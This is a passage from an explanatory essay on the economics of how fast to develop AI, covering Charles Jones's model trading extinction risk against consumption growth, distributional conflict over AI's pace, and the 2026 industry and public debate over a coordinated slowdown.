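In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much higher living standards. In the simplest version of his model, from a 2023 draft, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone each year. Society decides how many years to run it.

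Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. By that estimate, a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% that AI adds, so society should go ahead with developing it. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the risk cancels out the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

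| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years to run AI at a 1% yearly risk | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling is worth the same) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% of consumption, and society should stop developing AI at once in all three cases. Even infinite wealth would not justify much risk in the second and third cases, because wealth can make people only so much happier. The main exception is that people might accept a much larger risk if AI also cured cancer and heart disease, since they would be trading one danger of dying for another.

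Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so the table can't be used to decide when to stop developing AI. It does show that greater wealth is a weak reason to accept a serious risk of extinction, unless people value extra wealth almost as much as they get richer.

There is no social conflict in Jones's model because a single planner decides for everyone. But people with different incomes would disagree about how long to run AI. On the assumptions in the second row, someone who consumes half the average should want to run it for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average should want to stop immediately. The speed of AI development could therefore become a distributional conflict, because poorer people have more to gain from taking the risk. In practice, many poorer people may also want to slow down because they don't expect to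 receive the gains.

### How much weight the social-peace argument can bear

The models that economists use to think about speed mostly leave out the subject of the social-peace argument.

| Work | Speed it concerns | What the answer depends on | Includes social conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displacement | Workers are slow to change jobs | No |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displacement | Displaced workers can't borrow | No |
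| Yudkowsky | Growth, as a cause of AI progress | Safety research is hard to divide up | Only in readers' comments |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Technology in general | Dangers last until progress removes them | No |
| Jones | AI capability and growth together | How much people value extra wealth | No |

Ignoring growth's effect on social peace could be a serious mistake if that effect were large and quick, but the evidence suggests that growth changes attitudes only slightly and slowly. If people form their outlook mainly in childhood, only about 4% of the benefit would reach the adult population in the first ten years of a boom. In that time, companies could displace millions of workers, and a government could stop depending on its citizens.

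In Jones's model, at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, running AI for another year brings a loss worth 12% of consumption and a gain worth 10%. Social peace would change the decision only if each extra year made society permanently calmer, by an amount people valued at more than 2% of their consumption. Growth might do that in a country close to civil war, but it seems unlikely to in a rich democracy that is already growing.

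The argument is stronger against a very long delay. A generation of stagnation would be dangerous if Friedman is even partly right, and people would also lose decades of better medicine. If only one country slowed down, it might fall behind a rival and have reason to fear what the rival would do with its lead. These are good reasons to want AI's benefits eventually and to coordinate any slowdown between countries, but they don't show that social peace depends on getting the benefits two or five years sooner.

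### The debate over slowing down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. According to AFP's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), he wanted to understand the risks better. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reports that he also wanted independent evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, and governments to cooperate across borders, including with authoritarian states. Altman also supported pacing development, but other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

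News coverage of the dispute was mostly about safety and rivalry. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, US government reluctance and geopolitics as the main obstacles. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert said an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. None of these objections relies on the idea that growth makes people more cooperative.

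*AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, supports faster development without claiming that growth would make people more tolerant. It uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to argue that speed can make the world safer and that rich societies can pay to solve their problems.

Altman's support for pacing AI is compatible with his 2013 view that democracy needs growth. Companies have barely begun to use existing models, so the economy could speed up for years even if developers trained new ones more slowly.

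For the same reason, slowing the development of new models wouldn't settle the conflicts that AI has already caused. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) describes the public's growing unease and includes a photograph of protesters marching past AI companies' offices in London. They objected to the rapid spread of data centres and to AI's effects on society, and wanted a pause until Britain had laws to ensure safety and democratic control. If developers only trained new models more slowly, companies could still replace staff with existing models and build data centres to run them.
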